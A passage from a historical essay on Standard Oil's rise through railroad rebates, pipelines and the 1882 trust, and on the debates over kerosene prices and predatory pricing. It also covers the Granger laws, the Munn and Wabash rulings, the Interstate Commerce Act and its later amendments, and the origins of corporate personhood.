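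The evidence from 1872 mostly fits the theory. On Tarbell's figures, the South Improvement Company's stockholders owned about 4,600 barrels of daily refining capacity in a national total of at least 45,000. The railroads were therefore helping to create a dominant shipper, rather than choosing a group that already had far more capacity than the rest, as Montague thought. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls the theory the dominant explanation but sets out to revise it. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, disagrees with economists who see the rebates as the railroads' way of sharing real savings. The cartel was also in disarray for part of the period in which Standard grew fastest, so the depression that ruined many small refiners after 1872 must explain some of that growth.

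### Pipelines and the war of 1877

Most early pipelines carried crude less than about ten miles, from the wells to a railroad, and by 1874 there were too many of them to make money. That year Standard gained power over one of the largest systems, the United Pipe-Line Company, when its allies took six of the nine board seats. In September the railroads issued a new tariff, the Rutter Circular, which raised oil rates nearly to the level of the 1872 contracts. It gave a rebate of 22 cents a barrel, but only on oil from pipelines that kept to an agreed schedule of charges. Smaller lines outside the agreement had to join a larger system or sell, and United bought most of them within a year.

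The agreement collapsed in 1875. Standard then made a separate deal with the Erie and the New York Central. It split its own traffic equally between them and guaranteed the Erie 27 percent of all oil shipments, and in return it got a 10 percent rebate.

The Pennsylvania Railroad was allied with the Empire Transportation Company, which owned pipelines and in 1877 began to acquire and build refineries. The Erie and the New York Central saw this as a threat before Standard did, and at their suggestion Standard stopped shipping over the Pennsylvania in March. The Pennsylvania responded by carrying oil at 8 cents a barrel below cost for months. In October it gave up and signed a contract that made Standard the evener for the whole trade, responsible for seeing that each railroad got its agreed share of the oil. The contract sent 63 percent of the oil to New York and 37 percent to Philadelphia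 and Baltimore. A letter in the appendix to Tarbell's history, reproduced on the website PageTutor, shows that Standard promised one railroad to ship enough oil to bring its share, including other shippers' oil, to a third of the New York traffic, or 21 percent of the total.

The New York Central also began paying drawbacks to Standard again. The railroad had no oil terminals of its own and used Standard's. According to Crane, it paid Standard 18 cents for warehousing each barrel of a rival's oil, plus 10 percent of the freight. The railroad calculated this percentage on Standard's official rate, not on the rate the rival paid. If it gave the rival a secret discount, it still owed Standard the full amount, so it had less reason to offer one. Crane accepts that part of the payment was a fair charge for a real service but suspects the rest was a hidden tax on competitors.

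According to Montague, Standard and its allies controlled more than half of the country's refining by 1874 and about 95 percent by 1877 or 1878. A paper on the Columbia Law School site *American Legal History* cites Granitz and Klein for a figure of 90 percent in 1879. Montague's estimate is a share of the oil refined, while the 1879 figure is a share of refining capacity.

The authorities challenged little of this. In 1879 a Pennsylvania grand jury indicted Rockefeller and eight others for conspiracy, but the producers behind the case settled before trial. An *Agreement Between B. B. Campbell and the Pennsylvania Railroad Company* of April 1880 ended a related dispute over the railroad's discrimination in rates and cars. However, in the mid-1880s a federal judge removed the court-appointed manager of a small Ohio railroad, who had charged an independent refiner 35 cents a barrel and agreed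 to give 25 cents of it to Standard. Owning the pipelines was lawful, and Congress did not make them common carriers until 1906.

In 1879 the independent Tidewater company completed a pipeline about 110 miles long across the Alleghenies, which showed that oil could cross the mountains without a railroad. Standard built longer lines to the coast, and in 1883 it reached an agreement that left Tidewater 11.5 percent of the pipeline traffic. Standard could now deny its rivals cheap transport without the railroads' help.

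### The trust agreement of 1882

Standard Oil of Ohio had no clear legal power to own companies in other states, so when it acquired one, individuals held the shares for the benefit of Standard's stockholders. Its lawyer, Samuel Dodd, described the alliance of the 1870s as "a union, not of corporations, but of their stockholders". The companies stayed formally separate, but their presidents did not always control them. Jacob Vandergrift testified in 1879 that his Imperial Refinery had no control over its oil after refining it, as Tarbell reports in *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*.

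Dodd turned this loose arrangement into a formal one. Under an agreement of 2 January 1882, the stockholders of about forty companies transferred their shares to nine trustees, Rockefeller among them. In exchange they received trust certificates with a face value of $100 each, about $70 million in total. The trustees voted the shares, so they could choose the directors of every company. They also collected the dividends and paid them to the certificate holders. An owner who had held part of one refinery now had a claim on the profits of all the companies and no reason to compete.

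Because the trust was not a corporation, it had no charter for a state to revoke. It also filed no public reports, and its agreement remained secret until investigators obtained it in 1888. No statute prohibited such an arrangement in 1882. It was unclear whether the common law did, and no state asked a court to decide the question for Standard Oil until 1890.

### Ohio's judgment and New Jersey's charters

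In 1890 Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued Standard Oil of Ohio, which had a state charter. He argued that it had abused its powers by letting trustees in New York control it. The company replied that only its stockholders had signed the trust agreement. In March 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected this defence. The trustees held all but seven of the company's 35,000 shares, so the court treated the stockholders' act as the company's own. It ruled that the agreement aimed at a monopoly and was contrary to public policy, and it ordered the company to stop taking part. It did not revoke the charter, because Ohio had waited more than five years to sue, which was past the time limit for that penalty.

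Standard announced that it would dissolve the trust. Holders could exchange their trust certificates for small fractions of shares in each of twenty companies, but five years later nearly half the certificates were still outstanding. Meanwhile, the former trustees held majorities in the twenty companies and ran them together as before. A new attorney general, Frank Monnett, brought contempt proceedings in 1897, but they ended without a penalty after he left office.

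By then New Jersey had made the trust form unnecessary. Corporations had traditionally needed special permission to own shares in one another. Between 1888 and 1896, New Jersey changed its general incorporation law so that any company it chartered could own shares in companies from any state. The state charged fees and an annual tax on the charters, and by the early 1900s this income had helped it pay off its debt. The sugar trust was the first to switch, reorganizing as a New Jersey corporation in 1891 after losing a case in New York's highest court the year before.

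Standard followed in 1899, when its New Jersey company raised its authorized capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its own shares for the old certificates and the shares of the other companies. The same owners now controlled the same refineries and pipelines through a holding company instead of nine trustees. Ohio had ruled against an agreement among stockholders, but the stockholder was now a single company with a valid charter from New Jersey, which had no reason to help Ohio.

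A state that kept strict incorporation rules lost fees without stopping the combination, because the owners could incorporate elsewhere and still do business across the country. In 1899 Delaware adopted a law similar to New Jersey's to compete for those fees. State law now permitted the kind of combination that Ohio's court had condemned in 1892. The Sherman Act of 1890 still applied to Standard Oil's new company, but the federal government did not sue it until 1906.

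## Did the trusts and railroads harm the public?

Standard Oil's defenders answer the story of rebates and frightened sellers by pointing out, correctly, that kerosene became much cheaper. Rail freight did too. But people who argue about the trusts often have different harms in mind. Consumers lose if they pay more than they would have under competition. Rivals and suppliers lose if a company takes their business, or beats down their prices, by some means other than doing the job better. Self-government suffers if voters can no longer get the laws they want. A company can cause any one of these harms without the others, so cheaper kerosene doesn't settle the whole dispute.

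### Kerosene prices

The usual defence of Standard Oil is that prices fell. Sutter, in the opinion column *Did John D. Rockefeller lose money to make millions?*, writes that refined oil cost 30 cents a gallon in 1869 and 6 cents in 1897. Tarbell, Standard's best-known critic, also reported a fall. Her chapter on prices, available online as The Observatory's *Chapter 16*, puts export kerosene at 24¼ cents a gallon in 1871 and 5.19 cents in 1894, a drop of almost four fifths.

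Some of the fall in kerosene's price was general deflation. American wholesale prices fell by a little less than half between those years, so kerosene that only kept pace with them would have cost about 13 cents in 1894. Crude oil also became cheaper as drillers opened new fields, and Standard produced no crude of its own until 1889. In June 1872, on Tarbell's figures, a gallon of kerosene sold for 23 cents and a gallon of crude for about 9.4 cents. By 1894 crude had fallen to about 2 cents a gallon, and that drop accounts for roughly two fifths of the fall in kerosene's price since 1872.

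The margin between the two prices is a better guide to what refiners did. It had already fallen much of the way by 1870, before Standard dominated the industry, as pipelines replaced teams of horses at the wells and tank cars replaced barrels. The margin jumped when Rockefeller's combinations held together. The largest jump came in the winter of 1876–77, when the margin reached about 20 cents, up from 9 cents two years earlier. In 1877 Standard Oil of Ohio paid $3.2 million in dividends on capital of $3.5 million.

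The margin fell to 5 cents in 1879 and went no lower for the next ten years. Yet in those years Standard built its long pipelines, closed small refineries and found uses for waste it had once thrown away. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *Scale and Scope* (1990), reports that concentrating production in a few large plants cut the cost of making a gallon from about 1.5 cents to about half a cent. If Chandler and Tarbell are both right, Standard kept most of that saving for a decade. The margin fell again after 1889, when Standard's European sales were threatened by Russian oil and by an alliance between German importers and independent American refiners. Standard's report for 1889 nevertheless presented the reduction as a $2.7 million gift to consumers from the "consolidation of interests".

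Tarbell credited competition with every fall in the margin. That seems too strong, since the low of 1879 came when Standard and its allies already did at least nine tenths of the refining, although the Tidewater pipeline was then threatening to supply the rest. William Shughart's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2025), credits the company with making kerosene safer by removing impurities that made rivals' kerosene explode in lamps and, by his figure, killed 3,000 people a year. Consumers in the 1880s clearly paid less than their parents had, and probably more than they would have paid a competitive industry with the same pipelines. Nobody can say how much more, because it is unclear how soon a competitive industry would have built them.

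### Did Standard sell below cost?

Many Americans believed that Standard Oil had built its monopoly town by town, selling below cost until the local rival gave up and covering the losses with high prices elsewhere. Economists call this predatory pricing. McGee's *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) checked the belief against the record of the federal antitrust case, which runs to more than 13,500 pages. McGee writes that his Chicago colleague Aaron Director had already predicted the answer by logic alone, "without investigating the facts".

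Suppose a company with 75 percent of a market cuts its price below cost. It sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if everyone's costs are equal, it also loses about three times as much. The rivals can shut down for a while, let the company take the losses, and reopen when the price recovers. If they go bankrupt instead, somebody else can buy their idle plants. Buying the rivals is cheaper, and the monopoly profits then begin at once. The company can offer the sellers a share of those profits.

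The government counted 123 acquisitions by Standard, and McGee looked for testimony about every refinery known to be among them. He found no case of Standard using predatory price cuts to make a refiner sell. Among wholesalers and peddlers, he counted fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed to have anything to do with local price cutting. In Cleveland, for instance, a former employee blamed Standard's delivery wagons for ruining the independent oil peddlers. A Standard manager replied that the number of peddlers in the city fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908, while the number of natural-gas meters rose from zero to almost 84,000.

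McGee insisted this was "not a verdict of acquittal". He thought Standard had monopolized refining by merger, and he half regretted that it had not used price wars, since consumers would at least have got cheap oil while the wars lasted. His article became very influential despite this qualified conclusion. According to Giocoli's *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* (2022), Robert Bork and Ward Bowman relied on just two authorities, Director and McGee, in an early attack on antitrust law in *Fortune*. In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee among others when it described predatory pricing as rarely tried and even more rarely successful.

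Almost fifty years later, Dalton and Esposito (2007) published the first full re-examination of the record, *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, and found "considerable evidence of predatory pricing". Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, drew on their work and criticized McGee's reasoning. McGee had never defined "cost" or compared Standard's prices with it. When a former employee described a price war and a current one denied it, he tended to treat the denial as a refutation.

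Leslie's best evidence concerns the "bogus companies", sellers that Standard secretly owned and passed off as independents. Standard used as many as seven of them against Red C, a competitor in the South. They offered low prices to Red C's customers, while Standard's own customers in the same town kept paying the usual price. McGee assumes in his arithmetic that the predator loses money on everything it sells, but Standard avoided most of that loss by cutting prices through the bogus companies.

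Rivals did not always come back, either. In Colorado, a price war drove out the Rocky Mountain Oil Company. Kerosene then returned to its old price of 15 cents, and no new refineries opened in the region for eleven years. The Standard manager who set prices in Minnesota acknowledged selling there at a loss for most of 1903 and 1904. A 1907 federal report, which McGee never mentioned, found that Standard's St. Louis affiliate had gone from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents to attack new competitors in 1896.

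Whether Standard's pricing was predatory depends partly on how predation is defined and how freight is treated. Leslie himself objects that Dalton and Esposito's idea of predation would cover an efficient company that undercuts a rival and still makes money. Crane points out that if the drawbacks count as a genuine reduction in Standard's costs, most of the disputed sales were almost certainly above cost. Still, given the Minnesota admission and the St. Louis figures, Standard probably did sell below cost in some places to punish or discipline rivals. But the fights in Colorado, St. Louis and Minnesota all took place in the mid-1890s or later, long after Standard had acquired its monopoly, so they help to explain how it defended its position. McGee's explanation that it won that position through merger holds up well once the railroads' help is added.

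### Did Standard earn its rebates?

Crane set out to test the defence that a lower railroad rate for Standard was fair if its oil was cheaper to carry. The main example came from a 1908 pamphlet by Ambrose Winston. When the railroad mixed oil cars into other trains, a car took thirty days to go from Cleveland to New York and back. With sixty cars of oil a day, the railroad could run whole trains of them and cut the round trip to ten days. It then needed only a third as many cars, which reduced the investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also accepted the risk of fire, and in some places it provided tank cars and did the loading.

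Crane accepts that such savings existed, but nobody has shown that the rebates were in proportion to them. When Standard promised sixty carloads a day, it did not have that much oil of its own and had to make up the number with oil from other Cleveland refiners. Its lawyers had every reason to plead cost savings before the Supreme Court, but they mostly argued that rebates were common and had been legal. Crane also borrows Granitz and Klein's point that a shipper whose rate was low only because its costs were low would not need to stop the railroads from giving discounts to others.

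The New York Central's warehouse payments don't fit the defence any better. Part of the payment was a percentage of the freight charge, so Standard earned more on a rival's barrel that spent one day in its warehouse and then travelled 400 miles than on one that stayed two days and travelled 300. Crane answers his own question "both yes and no".

Shughart's 2025 Cato Institute essay takes the other side and concludes that the courts decided the Standard Oil case wrongly. He stresses that a railroad has to pay for its track and terminals whether or not it carries anything, so it will give a discount to a customer who can fill whole trains. Railroads were also reluctant to buy tank cars, which were useless for other freight, so Standard built them and leased them to the railroads. He sees the rebates as Standard's share of the gain. This sensibly explains a discount on Standard's own oil, but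 it does not explain why a railroad would pay Standard a drawback, which was a share of the freight charges on a competitor's oil. Shughart and a co-author tried to justify the drawbacks in 2011, and Crane replied the next year, but the 2025 essay does not cite Crane's reply, Leslie, or Dalton and Esposito. For predatory pricing, it relies on McGee.

### Dealers, refiners and producers

Shughart also points out that Tarbell's brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's chief rivals, and that he checked her articles. That is a reason to read her accounts of Standard's victims with care, although many quote letters and sworn testimony. Her chapter on marketing, The Observatory's *Chapter 10*, describes records that Standard kept of its competitors' shipments. Railroad freight clerks reported each shipment's sender, buyer and quantity, and Standard's offices made out a card for each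 grocer who bought independent oil. An agent then called on the grocer and pressed him to cancel the order. In 1894 a firm in Lockhart, Texas, wrote that one such agent had offered it a monthly salary to stop selling oil and threatened to undercut it if it refused. When the firm asked whether oil would stay cheap afterwards, the agent said the price would go up at once.

Standard's managers blamed overzealous employees, but that is hard to believe when the practice had its own filing system. Not all of the company's rivals suffered, however. H. C. Boardman, whom Standard had dismissed, started selling oil in Augusta, Georgia, with $3,000. He took a third of the city's kerosene trade and testified that he had made a profit every month. Some of the complainants had themselves started the price wars they complained of.

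Pipelines did more lasting damage, because a rival could do little about them. An independent refiner in the early 1900s paid Standard 60 cents a barrel to collect crude and bring it to New York. Tarbell estimated that the same service cost Standard 10 to 12 cents at most. The difference came to more than a cent a gallon, at a time when a quarter of a cent was a good profit on export oil. Crude producers also paid for Standard's position through its charges for gathering and storage. Cheap crude lowered the price of kerosene, but where it was cheap because Standard was almost the only buyer, consumers gained partly at the producers' expense.

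### What were the railroads worth?

Freight rates fell during the 1890s, while wholesale prices ended the decade about where they had started. Railroads earned an average of 0.94 cents for carrying a ton one mile in 1890 and 0.73 cents in 1900, according to Interstate Commerce Commission statistics. Steel rails and heavier trains explain much of the drop. But these figures are averages, and a farmer whose town had only one railroad could pay far more per mile than a merchant in Chicago.

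The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure how much the whole country gained from railroads. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he estimated what it would have cost to move American farm products in 1890 by boat and wagon, including the cost of slower journeys and frozen canals, and subtracted what it had cost with railroads. The difference, which he called the "social saving", was less than 3 percent of the national product, which surprised historians who had thought railroads indispensable. Fogel believed even this estimate was too high, because without railroads farmers would have grown and shipped different things, and the country could have dug about 5,000 more miles of canals.

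Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to Fogel's question in 2016. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties by rail, water and wagon, and used these routes to calculate each county's "market access", which is high when the county can reach many large markets at low cost. They compared the growth of market access between 1870 and 1890 with the change in farmland values. They estimated that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent, equivalent to an annual loss of about 3.2 percent of national product. Building more canals would have offset little of this loss.

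Two very different methods thus give fairly close totals, at least for agriculture. But both compare railroads with no railroads, while the farmers who campaigned against railroad companies wanted the same trains at lower and more equal rates. The 60 percent figure is also relevant to their complaint, because if most of a farm's value depended on the railroad, its owner had a great deal to lose from whoever set the rate.

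### Robber barons or organizers?

Historians have argued over these men along similar lines. Matthew Josephson published *The Robber Barons* in 1934, during the Depression, and portrayed them as predators who seized the country's resources and corrupted its politics. Allan Nevins replied in 1940 with a biography of Rockefeller, in which he argued that Rockefeller brought order to a chaotic and wasteful industry and cared more about achievement than money. But Nevins also condemned the South Improvement Company's drawbacks.

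Chandler was less interested in whether the industrialists were good men than in why their companies grew. *The Visible Hand* (1977) argues that railroads, and then manufacturers, grew large because salaried managers could coordinate a huge flow of goods more cheaply than the market could. Standard Oil's record supports this explanation, since the company dismantled at least 75 of the refineries it had bought and made far more oil in about 20.

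Richard White's *Railroaded* argues that the western companies were badly managed and built lines decades before there was enough traffic to pay for them. Investors, settlers and Native Americans suffered as a result. White does not deny that railroads were useful, but he asks whether the country needed so many, so soon and on those terms, a question neither Fogel nor Donaldson and Hornbeck set out to answer. His account is easier to reconcile with Chandler's than it looks, because Chandler drew mainly on the busy eastern lines and White on the transcontinentals.

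### What prices cannot measure

McGee concedes in a footnote that his argument ignores "certain moral issues", and adds that economics is of little use in dealing with them. Political power is similarly hard to assess with economics. In April 1891 the vice-president of Standard's Texas affiliate told his Dallas agent to set prices that would prevent an independent dealer named Clem "from doing any business". In the same letter he asked the agent to attend the next evening's city council meeting and oppose a permit for a rival's oil store, unless the building was as expensive as the company's own. Kerosene buyers in Dallas may well have gained from the low prices, but the prices could not show whether the councillors cared about fire safety or about pleasing the company.

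The estimates for railroads also leave out political influence. Fogel's social saving would be the same however many votes in Congress Huntington had bought. An efficient company can still do political harm, because it can spend profits from lower costs on lobbying just as it can spend profits from secret rebates.

Between 1878 and 1880, Pennsylvania's oil producers backed a bill in Congress to regulate interstate commerce and pressed their state legislature for tougher laws against railroad discrimination. They dropped the campaign for federal regulation when they settled their lawsuits, and Congress passed no such law until 1887. The price of kerosene cannot show whether too few voters cared or whether the companies' friends blocked a law that most voters wanted.

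## Why did railroad regulation take decades to work?

The oil producers who campaigned for a federal railroad law in the late 1870s had allies among Midwestern farmers, who complained that shipping freight a short distance often cost more than shipping it a long one. *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, a Supreme Court decision published in the *U.S. Reports*, concerns a typical case. The railroad charged $39, or 15 cents per 100 pounds, to carry 26,000 pounds of corn from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. It charged $65, or 25 cents per 100 pounds, for the same weight of similar freight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York on the same route.

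A railroad could defend charging more for a shorter trip. Peoria had river shipping and several competing lines, so the railroad had to match their prices or lose traffic that helped pay for its track. But a farmer near Gilman paid $26 more for the shorter trip, and he suspected, often correctly, that he was making up for the low rates in Peoria.

### The Granger laws

Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws against such rates between 1871 and 1874. The laws took their name from the Grange, a farmers' organization, though merchants in the river towns wanted them too. Iowa and Wisconsin set maximum rates by statute. Minnesota did the same in 1871, then gave the job to a commission in 1874. Illinois banned higher charges for shorter hauls in 1871, but its supreme court struck down the ban because it covered fair differences in rates as well as unfair ones. In 1873 the legislature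 replaced it with a law that let railroads justify a difference in court and required the state's commission to draw up maximum rates that courts would presume reasonable.

The railroads resisted most openly in Wisconsin. After the state passed the Potter Law in 1874, the presidents of its two largest railroads wrote to the governor that they would not follow the new rates. That September, the state supreme court ordered them to obey. The companies then blamed the law for the lack of new railroad building in the state. The law's effect is hard to judge because building had slowed nationwide after the financial panic of 1873, but towns still waiting for a railroad took the claim seriously.

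Minnesota repealed its law in 1875, Wisconsin in 1876 and Iowa in 1878. Each replaced it with commissioners who could investigate and advise but not set rates. Only Illinois kept a strong law. So in Minnesota and Wisconsin the railroads had won back most of what they had lost even before the Supreme Court decided whether such laws were valid.

### *Munn* and *Wabash*

The Court answered in March 1877, in a case about grain warehouses. Illinois had limited what Chicago's warehouses could charge to two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. Ira Munn and his partner charged more and operated without the licence the law required. They argued that the state was taking their property by limiting what they could earn from it.

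Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for a majority of seven to two, relied on an old rule of English law that an owner who devotes his property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Common carriers had long been subject to this rule. Waite found that Chicago's warehouses were too, because grain from much of the Midwest had to pass through them and the nine firms that ran them agreed on their prices each year. Such a business was "affected with a public interest", so the legislature could limit its charges. If legislators abused this power, voters would have to remove them. Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that a legislature could use this reasoning to set the price of almost anything. The Court later put constitutional limits on how low a state could set rates.

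On the same day, the Court upheld the railroad laws of Iowa, Wisconsin and Minnesota. It also ruled that until Congress acted, a state could regulate railroads within its borders even if doing so indirectly affected people elsewhere.

Nine years later the Supreme Court withdrew that permission. Illinois had sued the Wabash railroad over the Peoria and Gilman rates. The Illinois judges had conceded that each charge paid for one unbroken journey to New York, the Court notes in an extract reprinted by History Matters, a teaching website. They had still applied the state's law to the part of the journey inside Illinois. In October 1886 the Court rejected this by six to three, in an opinion by Justice Samuel Miller. He reasoned that if Illinois could regulate its part of a through rate, so could every other state on the route, and their rules might conflict. The Constitution gave Congress power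 over commerce among the states, and Miller thought that rates for such journeys needed a single national rule.

After *Wabash*, states could still set rates for journeys that began and ended inside their borders, so lecture notes on the political science site Voteview go too far in describing the ruling as in effect reversing *Munn*. Minnesota gave its commission that power again in 1887, and Iowa gave its commission the same power in 1888. But much of the grain that farmers sold went to other states, and no government regulated interstate rates after *Wabash* because Congress had passed no law on them. This differed from preemption, which some politicians now want for state AI laws, because no federal law had displaced the Illinois one.

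### How Congress filled the gap

Congress had been working on railroad regulation for more than a decade. In December 1878, John Reagan of Texas got a bill through the House that banned rebates, higher charges for shorter hauls, and pools, which were agreements among competing railroads to share traffic or revenue. Shippers would enforce it by suing. The Senate preferred a bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois, which would create a commission and was more lenient toward the railroads.

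Some of the delay came from House members who were undecided. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) analysed every House vote on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. It found that members' general political positions were a poor predictor of their early votes but predicted most votes well by the mid-1880s. Southern members were consistently the core of support for regulation. Debate on the bill also included other disputes, such as whether to forbid railroads from discriminating against passengers by color, on which the House held several close votes in December 1884.

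Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast argue in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987) that *Wabash* ended a ten-year stalemate between a House dominated by short-haul shippers and a Senate dominated by railroads. The two chambers reached a compromise within six weeks of the ruling. Poole and Rosenthal reply that the debates before October 1886 had already made some federal law certain. Both chambers had passed bills by the end of July. *Wabash* probably affected when Congress acted more than whether it did, since shippers who had lost the protection of state law were less able to hold out for a perfect bill.

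President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887. It required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates and pools, and made railroads publish their rates. It also prohibited charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". This qualification and the Interstate Commerce Commission came from the Senate, while the ban on pools came from the House.

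The new Interstate Commerce Commission could hear complaints, call witnesses, inspect a railroad's books and order it to stop breaking the law. But if the railroad ignored the order, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court could hear the whole case again with new evidence. Railroads sometimes saved their best evidence for the judge. Getting testimony was also difficult. In 1892 the Supreme Court let a Chicago grain dealer refuse to answer questions about rebates because he might incriminate himself. It took a new immunity law, which the Court upheld in 1896, to compel such testimony.

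### The decisions of 1897

For its first ten years, the commission assumed it could replace an unreasonable rate with a lower one. In the *Maximum Rate* case of May 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The commission had ordered lower rates on goods going from Cincinnati and Chicago to cities in the South. Justice David Brewer reasoned that setting future rates, unlike judging past ones, was a legislative power, and that Congress would have granted it explicitly if it had meant to. The commission could still condemn a rate of 25 cents, but the railroad could then charge 24, and the shipper had to complain again.

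The second decision, *Alabama Midland*, came in November and concerned the short-haul rule. Railroads charged more to carry goods to Troy, Alabama, than to carry them through Troy to Montgomery, about fifty miles farther on. Montgomery had more railroads and a navigable river. The Court held that this competition made the circumstances dissimilar, so the rule did not apply. Competition at the far end was the main reason railroads charged less for long hauls, so the ruling exempted nearly every case that had led farmers to demand the rule.

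Justice John Marshall Harlan, in dissent, wrote that the decision went far to make the commission "a useless body, for all practical purposes". Brewer's reading of the statute was defensible, since Congress had left out the power to set rates, perhaps because the two chambers could not agree on it. The *Alabama Midland* ruling is harder to defend, because it left a central section of the Act with almost no force. Congress had changed the rules, but the Supreme Court could still keep them from having much effect. Between 1887 and 1905, the commission lost fifteen of the sixteen cases it took part in there.

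### Three repairs

Congress needed three more statutes to repair the Act. The Elkins Act of 1903 dealt with rebates, which the railroads wanted to stop paying. Prosecutors had often needed to show that another shipper paid more for the same service. The Elkins Act made any departure from the published rate an offence, and held both the railroad company and the shipper who took the rebate liable. The commission still had no power over the published rate.

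The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing, and its order took effect without a court's approval. A railroad that objected had to go to court, and risked a fine of $5,000 for each day it disobeyed. Before 1906, railroads had gained from delay because they collected the old rate while a case went on. The act also let the commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, which made it harder to hide payments to favoured shippers. Conservative senators wanted judges to review the merits of each order. The final text was vague on this, but in 1910 the Supreme Court decided that judges should not overrule the commission merely because they thought an order unwise.

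The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 restored the short-haul rule by deleting the phrase about similar circumstances. Railroads now needed the commission's approval for any exception. The act also let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and required the railroad to prove that the increase was reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the new short-haul rule in 1914, more than forty years after Illinois first tried to impose one.

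### Did the railroads want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroads, rather than farmers, were the most important supporters of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. In his account, they wanted stable rates and profits, which their own pools had failed to provide. According to a critical article, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson, 1967), Kolko admitted that the railroads did not start the movement and that no law could pass without shippers' support. But he thought the shippers were so divided that the railroads could always find some to speak for them. He also thought railroads preferred a federal regulator because they had less influence over the states.

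Good evidence supports part of this. Albert Fink, who ran the pool of the main lines between Chicago and the East, told the Senate in 1879 that he approved of banning rebates and publishing rates. According to the Mises Institute's history, he also wanted a federal commission to legalize and enforce pooling. The Elkins Act fits Kolko's argument even better, because it banned the secret discounts that cartel members could not stop each other from giving. Harbeson accepts that railroads earned more once the discounts stopped, but objects that nobody has shown a significant rise in published rates.

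In 1887, however, Congress banned the pools that Fink had asked it to enforce. An essay on the economics website Econlib makes the related criticism that Kolko treated railroads' support for "a commission" as support for regulation in general, though railroad managers could sincerely want a commission that only publicized complaints and still fight one that set rates.

*Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) offers another explanation. Different interests were strong in each chamber of Congress, so a bill had to give something to more than one of them to pass. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast find that the Act was therefore neither purely a way to protect railroad cartels nor purely a remedy for railroad abuses. Short-haul shippers and some railroads both gained from it.

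Their 1987 paper explains how the short-haul rule could help both short-haul shippers and railroads. Under a strict version of the rule, the Wabash can keep its 15-cent rate from Peoria only if it cuts its rate from Gilman to 15 cents as well. It may prefer to raise the Peoria rate and lower the Gilman rate until they meet. Its competitors also serve towns like Gilman, so they too become less eager to cut prices in Peoria. Short-haul shippers pay less, long-haul shippers pay more, and the railroads may earn more without making any agreement.

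Gilligan and colleagues tested this with monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888, looking for unusual gains around the *Wabash* decision and in the spring of 1887, when the commission started work. Over the two periods combined, shares in coal companies, which shipped mostly over short distances, rose 15.8 percent more than general conditions would explain. Southern railroads gained 13.1 percent and the lines between Chicago and the East 11 percent. The gains of the other three groups of railroads were too small to distinguish from chance. If the Act had mainly rescued failing cartels, railroads with unstable cartels should have gained most, but the southern lines already had the most successful one. However, the test compared only five groups of railroads over a few months. The three economists later found that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul rule had reduced some of the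 railroads' gains in a way that did not fit their theory.

The economists' account of the voting also has problems. On 30 July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104, counting absent members who had announced their positions. Members from the former Confederacy favored Reagan's bill by 57 to 4. Poole and Rosenthal found that the economists' measures of local interests, such as farmland values and railroad profits, correctly classified 81 percent of the votes, while a member's general position, estimated from his whole voting record, correctly classified 92 percent. They suggest that Southerners resented railroads that Northern investors increasingly owned. This evidence further weakens Kolko's view that the railroads were the main force behind the law. The law could still have been a compromise, since a member's general position may itself reflect years of bargaining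 among interests, and Poole and Rosenthal accept that hard bargaining preceded the votes.

Kolko's argument is weakest after 1906. Once the commission had real power over rates, it did not behave like a captured regulator, one that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Railroads in the East and West asked for general rate increases in 1910, when their wages and other costs were rising. The commission used its new powers to suspend the increases, and in February 1911 it refused them.

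## How far did the courts shield corporations?

The Interstate Commerce Commission lost its early cases because of what Congress had written, so Congress could fix the problem with new statutes. A ruling that a law violates the Constitution is much harder to undo, because that takes an amendment or a change of mind among the judges. From the 1890s, railroads won such rulings under the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states had ratified in 1868 to protect people freed from slavery. It forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny any person the equal protection of the laws.

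### How corporations became "persons"

White butchers in New Orleans brought the first major case under the Fourteenth Amendment, against a slaughterhouse monopoly that Louisiana had granted. They lost by one vote in 1873. Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the majority, doubted that the equal protection clause would ever apply to anything except discrimination against Black Americans.

Corporations already had some constitutional rights by then. *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) traces these to 1809, when the Bank of the United States sued a Georgia tax collector who had seized two boxes of its silver. The bank wanted a federal court to hear the case, which required the two sides to be citizens of different states. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that a corporation was not a citizen, but he let the bank sue in federal court because its members were.

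In December 1882 the Southern Pacific argued in a tax case that the Fourteenth Amendment protected it. Its lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment. Earlier that year he had turned down a seat on the Supreme Court after the Senate confirmed him. He showed the justices an unpublished journal of the committee's work and told them that the drafters had changed "citizens" to "person" to include corporations. Winkler found that this claim was untrue. An account from Boston University adds that Conkling's fellow lawyers discovered the falsehood, and that he was no longer on the railroad's legal team in later cases.

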